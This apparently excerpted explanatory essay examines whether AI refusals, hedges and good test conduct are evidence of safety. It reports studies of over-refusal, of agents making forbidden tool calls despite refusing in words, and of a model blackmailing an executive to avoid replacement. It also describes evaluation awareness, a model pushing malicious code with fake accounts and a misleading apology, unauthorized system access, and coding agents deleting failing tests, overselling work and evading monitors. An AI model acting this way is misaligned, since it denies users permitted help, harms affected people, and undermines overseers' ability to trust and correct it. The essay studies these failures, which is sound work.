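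Some of the bolder behavior was itself evidence about safety. An illegal U-turn or a lane change without a signal is a small failure, and a bystander who saw several would have had reason to wonder which other rules the cars might break. Going first at a stop sign after arriving first gave no such reason, because it is legal and normal.

The school-bus fault would have been very hard to spot from how a car generally drove. Cars with and without the fault would both stop for a bus, so seeing one stop was almost no evidence either way. An observer needed to see whether the car stayed stopped until the bus folded its stop arm back. Austin's school district was better placed than any bystander to notice cars that drove on too early, because it could collect reports from many buses, some with cameras aimed at passing traffic.

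Waymo's driving style did help people predict what the cars would ordinarily do next, which is useful when deciding whether to merge or cross. But a software update could make those predictions outdated. The pedestrian Bindley interviewed was used to cars that followed traffic laws strictly. He was caught off guard when one accelerated just behind him, with nothing on its outside to show that it now drove differently.

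## Refusals, hedges and good conduct in language models

A language model shows caution mainly in words, by refusing requests, hedging answers, adding warnings or asking permission before acting. A developer can train a model to sound careful without making it much better at recognizing danger, just as engineers can make a self-driving car brake gently without improving its vision.

In a common training method, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly. If people prefer a refusal to instructions for making a weapon, the model will refuse such requests more often. But this method rewards the text of the refusal, so the model may learn to refuse whenever a request contains alarming words.

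*OR-Bench* (2024), a set of test questions, measures over-refusal, which it defines as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. For example, a model should be able to describe Harry Potter's criminal history or tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Safety training often makes over-refusal worse. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), one existing training method made models refuse a high share of harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless ones than before. A new method, which has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning, reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it.

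### Whether models that refuse more are safer

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected more than seven million answers from 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The table shows results for five of the models on the OR-Bench prompts.

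| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Llama refused harmless prompts 14 times as often as Qwen but was no better at avoiding unsafe answers. Airavata refused the most and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic prompts. DeepSeek refused the least and did worst, so a model that almost never refuses isn't reassuring either.

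With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The two AI judges that graded the answers also disagreed substantially about which ones were harmful, and most of the models were old.

Still, the result matters for ordinary users. They rarely ask for anything harmful, so nearly every refusal they see is an over-refusal. If over-refusal is unrelated to harmful compliance, they can learn almost nothing from these refusals about how the model would respond to a dangerous request.

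Caution about one subject may not extend to another. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, while Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9 percent of the toxic prompts about mental disability. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models generally protected prominent racial and religious groups more than they protected disabled people.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a robot that looks after patients. Over-refusal and violations were again practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. The models with the fewest violations, from the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini families, refused no more harmless instructions than models with many more violations did. But within these safer families, the more conservative versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

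These two findings are compatible, because whether a model refuses a request depends both on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and on how strict it is. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses anything above a cutoff, and that the scores for each kind of request follow a bell curve. The average harmful request scores three standard deviations above the average harmless one in model A, but only one above it in model B. The table shows each model with a permissive cutoff and a strict one.

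| Model and cutoff | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, permissive | 2% | 84% | 82 points |
| A, strict | 16% | 98% | 82 points |
| B, permissive | 16% | 50% | 34 points |
| B, strict | 50% | 84% | 34 points |

Making either model stricter prevents some harm. But the strict version of B refuses half of all harmless requests and still complies with as many harmful ones as the permissive version of A. Someone who judged the models by how often they refused would think B was safer.

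The last column is Youden's J, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of request. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses a version of it to compare 19 leading models on biology prompts, and argues that refusal rate alone ranks them wrongly. It also notes that AI companies now compete to have fewer false refusals. A model that refuses less than its predecessor may therefore be better at telling requests apart, or its developer may just have moved the cutoff for refusing.

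The trade-off seems more visible on harder prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test on national security and public safety, found no model with both a harmful compliance score below 15 percent and an over-refusal score below 2 percent. Claude and GPT models complied with few harmful requests but varied more in how often they refused harmless ones. DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen models tended to do the opposite. Refusing more may be some evidence of safety on this test, but it's weak evidence about any single model.

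People who try to bypass a model's refusals sometimes succeed, so a refusal in ordinary use does not show what a determined person could obtain.

### From chat to actions

Many language models now work as agents, using tools such as software that sends email or changes records. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to this work by giving five open-weight models matched versions of 384 harmful requests. In one version the model could only reply in words, while in another it had tools for tasks such as placing a trade or changing a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that requested protected health data or left out a required authorization.

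| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe call when tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |

Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to fail to carry over to requests with tools. Part of the gap may come from wording, because only the requests with tools named the tools.

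Command R looks the safest in the last column partly because it made few tool calls of any kind. It used a tool for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers used the average difference in these numbers between harmful and harmless chat requests to measure a refusal signal. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. When a safe run was compared with an unsafe one, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76 to 86 percent of the time. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model made no call.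 The signal behind refusals in chat therefore has some influence on actions, but it explains only part of the gap.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had earlier found a similar gap in six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models sometimes refused in words but took the forbidden action anyway. Even when instructed to check that every action was authorized, they did this 219 times, or in about 5 percent of runs. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document.

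Under other instructions, which encouraged the models to use their tools, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in only 16 percent of runs. Among runs that ended in a refusal revealing no private data, the figure was 21 percent. Such a refusal was therefore very weak evidence that the model had made no forbidden calls, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. For Claude, the corresponding figures were 74 and 93 percent, a ratio of about 4.5, so a user should draw quite different conclusions from the same polite refusal depending on which model gave it.

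With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this lead to Claude not using any tools, which happened in 74 percent of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

This comparison may be unfair to Claude. In most of the test's domains, any call to a tool that accessed data was forbidden, so making no call was the right response. Leaving out the runs without calls removes most of Claude's successes. To distinguish good judgment from general reluctance to use tools, we would need to know how often each model used its tools for legitimate requests. Gupta and colleagues could tell from this kind of evidence that Command R was reluctant in general.

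Safe behavior also depended heavily on instructions that users often cannot see. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls 73 percent of the time when the instructions emphasized safety and 16 percent when they encouraged tool use. So a person who finds the model careful in one company's product has little reason to expect the same care in another's.

A refusal may also not last. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that initially refused a dangerous request carried it out later in the same interaction. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did so after at most 10 percent of their refusals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after 47 percent and Mistral Large 3 after 60 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76 percent of cases and gave way after 8 percent of those refusals, so its refusals lasted in about 70 percent of all cases. GPT-4o initially refused in 57 percent of cases, and its refusals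 lasted in below 43 percent of all cases.

Training a model to refuse in chat can make its actions safer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. In three cases, the models then made fewer tool calls for harmful requests and behaved normally on the harmless ones tested. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer tool calls for harmful requests, but its rate of tool use for harmless requests fell to about 81 percent. These were pilot experiments with one training run each, so they show that refusal training can carry over to tool use, but not how often it does.

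### Hedges and what users believe

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI's hedges affect whether people believe its answers. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have relied less on its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

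Hedging doesn't always make people more accurate. Suppose people accept 90 percent of a system's answers, and hedging every answer reduces this to 80 percent. When they reject an answer, their own answer is right half the time. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the hedges lower people's accuracy from 86 to 82 percent. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, the hedges raise their accuracy from 41 to 42 percent. A hedge, like a robot's hesitation, is much more useful if it appears mainly when the system is about to be wrong.

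Developers may be able to make hedges more informative by basing them on the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, which serves as a measure of its confidence. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared this internal confidence with how likely people thought the answers were to be right.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

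People also use the answers they have seen to predict how a model will do on other questions. For example, someone who sees a model solve a difficult physics problem may assume that it can do simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform as People Expect?*, using about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. They asked people how seeing a right or wrong answer to one question changed their expectations for another. These changes followed consistent, partly predictable patterns, but models' abilities did not always match people's expectations.

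The researchers found that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions that people choose to give them. Suppose people trust a weak model with only 20 questions, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model impresses them, so they trust it with 80, and it gets 72 right. The stronger model's error rate is 10 percent instead of 5, and it makes eight mistakes instead of one.

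People may generalize from refusals in a similar way. Someone who sees a chatbot refuse to help with a crime might expect it to protect private records when it works as an agent. Vafa and colleagues studied right and wrong answers, so their results don't show how strongly people make this inference. Cartagena and Teixeira's results do show that the inference can be wrong.

### When a model may recognize a test

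Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. It makes good conduct in a test less informative, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will get much the same results as one that always behaves well.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a large difference of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment*. They had models manage email at an invented company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test.

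The researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so a model already likely to choose blackmail might also be more likely to describe the scenario as real. What a model writes about a scenario also may not match what determines its behavior. The figures therefore do not prove that recognizing a test caused the better behavior, although that is a plausible explanation.

If it was the cause, a model could seem to improve greatly without becoming any safer in real use. A version that recognizes half of its tests and has the blackmail rates above will resort to blackmail in about 31 percent of test runs. If the next version has the same two rates but recognizes 90 percent of its tests, its measured rate will fall to about 11 percent, even though it is just as likely to resort to blackmail when it takes the situation to be real. Forecasts of rare answers could be too low for the same reason.

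Evaluators faced this problem after a serious incident in July 2026, which XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could attack simulated computer networks. Claude Mythos 5 mistakenly treated a real developer's software project as a target, submitted malicious code to it and used fake accounts to press for approval.

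When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again. The apology would have looked responsible to anyone who didn't check the new code. Nobody approved the changes, and AISI found no real harm.

Mythos 5 went outside the permitted limits in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous operations, so this is not an estimate of how often the model would do this for ordinary users.

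Anthropic and AISI found far less of this behavior in newer models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the evaluation. Either explanation would lead to the same good results, so the lower rate alone is not evidence for one over the other.

Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation affected real companies or people.

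Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. That is somewhat reassuring, but the models had fewer opportunities than that total suggests. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million records, about 2 percent, for closer review of possible internet access. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

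### Why evaluators judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives several reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Good conduct in tests directly supports only the second reason. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

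METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

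METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence that these models are aligned, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its aims. Limited capability also provides less reassurance with each more capable model, even if the new model refuses, hedges and asks permission exactly as the old one did.

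A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that this could happen soon. The evaluators had far more access to Anthropic's data this time and considered the danger of models speeding up AI research. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

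Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from the alignment test results companies publish whether training has improved their models' conduct in general or just taught them to do well on those tests. The training method described earlier could do either, because it rewards whatever the raters or automated graders can see.

### Testing conduct in ordinary use

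Good conduct in language models may still be mostly genuine. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned," though he was very worried about future ones. This was one researcher's opinion in November 2025, before the incidents with Mythos 5. But it's a reasonable reading of how models behave in most conversations, where they do roughly what people ask and cause no obvious harm.

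Evaluation awareness distorts test results only to the extent that a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. If the model were equally likely to suspect a test in both settings, and its behavior depended only on that suspicion, its test results would still predict its behavior in real use. One way to check for a difference is to measure the same behavior in real use.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat, and the rest from Transluce, the research organization that published the study. An AI judge looked for overselling, in which the agent made its work seem more complete or reliable than it was, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened checks on its work without the user's permission. The judge marked a case as severe if the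 misconduct was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences.

| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Most sessions contained no severe misconduct of either kind, which supports the view that agents' good conduct is not just a performance for evaluators. Transluce found no severe monitor evasion in its own 3,671 sessions, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.08 percent for the rate in similar sessions. The SWE-chat rate was more than 20 times that limit, so the clean record in Transluce's sessions would have been a poor guide to agents' conduct with SWE-chat's users and tasks.

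Some of the misconduct would have looked conscientious to a user who read only the agents' reports. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then gave the user a tidy summary with a check mark beside "Integration Tests Converted." Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Users would have had to inspect the code or the session record to find these problems.

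The percentages depend on the AI judge, although the researchers designed its instructions to avoid false alarms in severe cases. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, nonrandom set of sessions.

Ordinary use is a much better test of overselling than of blackmail or sabotage. An agent can exaggerate its success in almost any session, so a few thousand sessions are enough to measure how often it does, but few sessions give it an opportunity for blackmail. Companies can look for rarer misconduct in much larger records, as Anthropic did after the cybersecurity incidents, but the reliability of a clean result depends on how well the monitoring detects misconduct.
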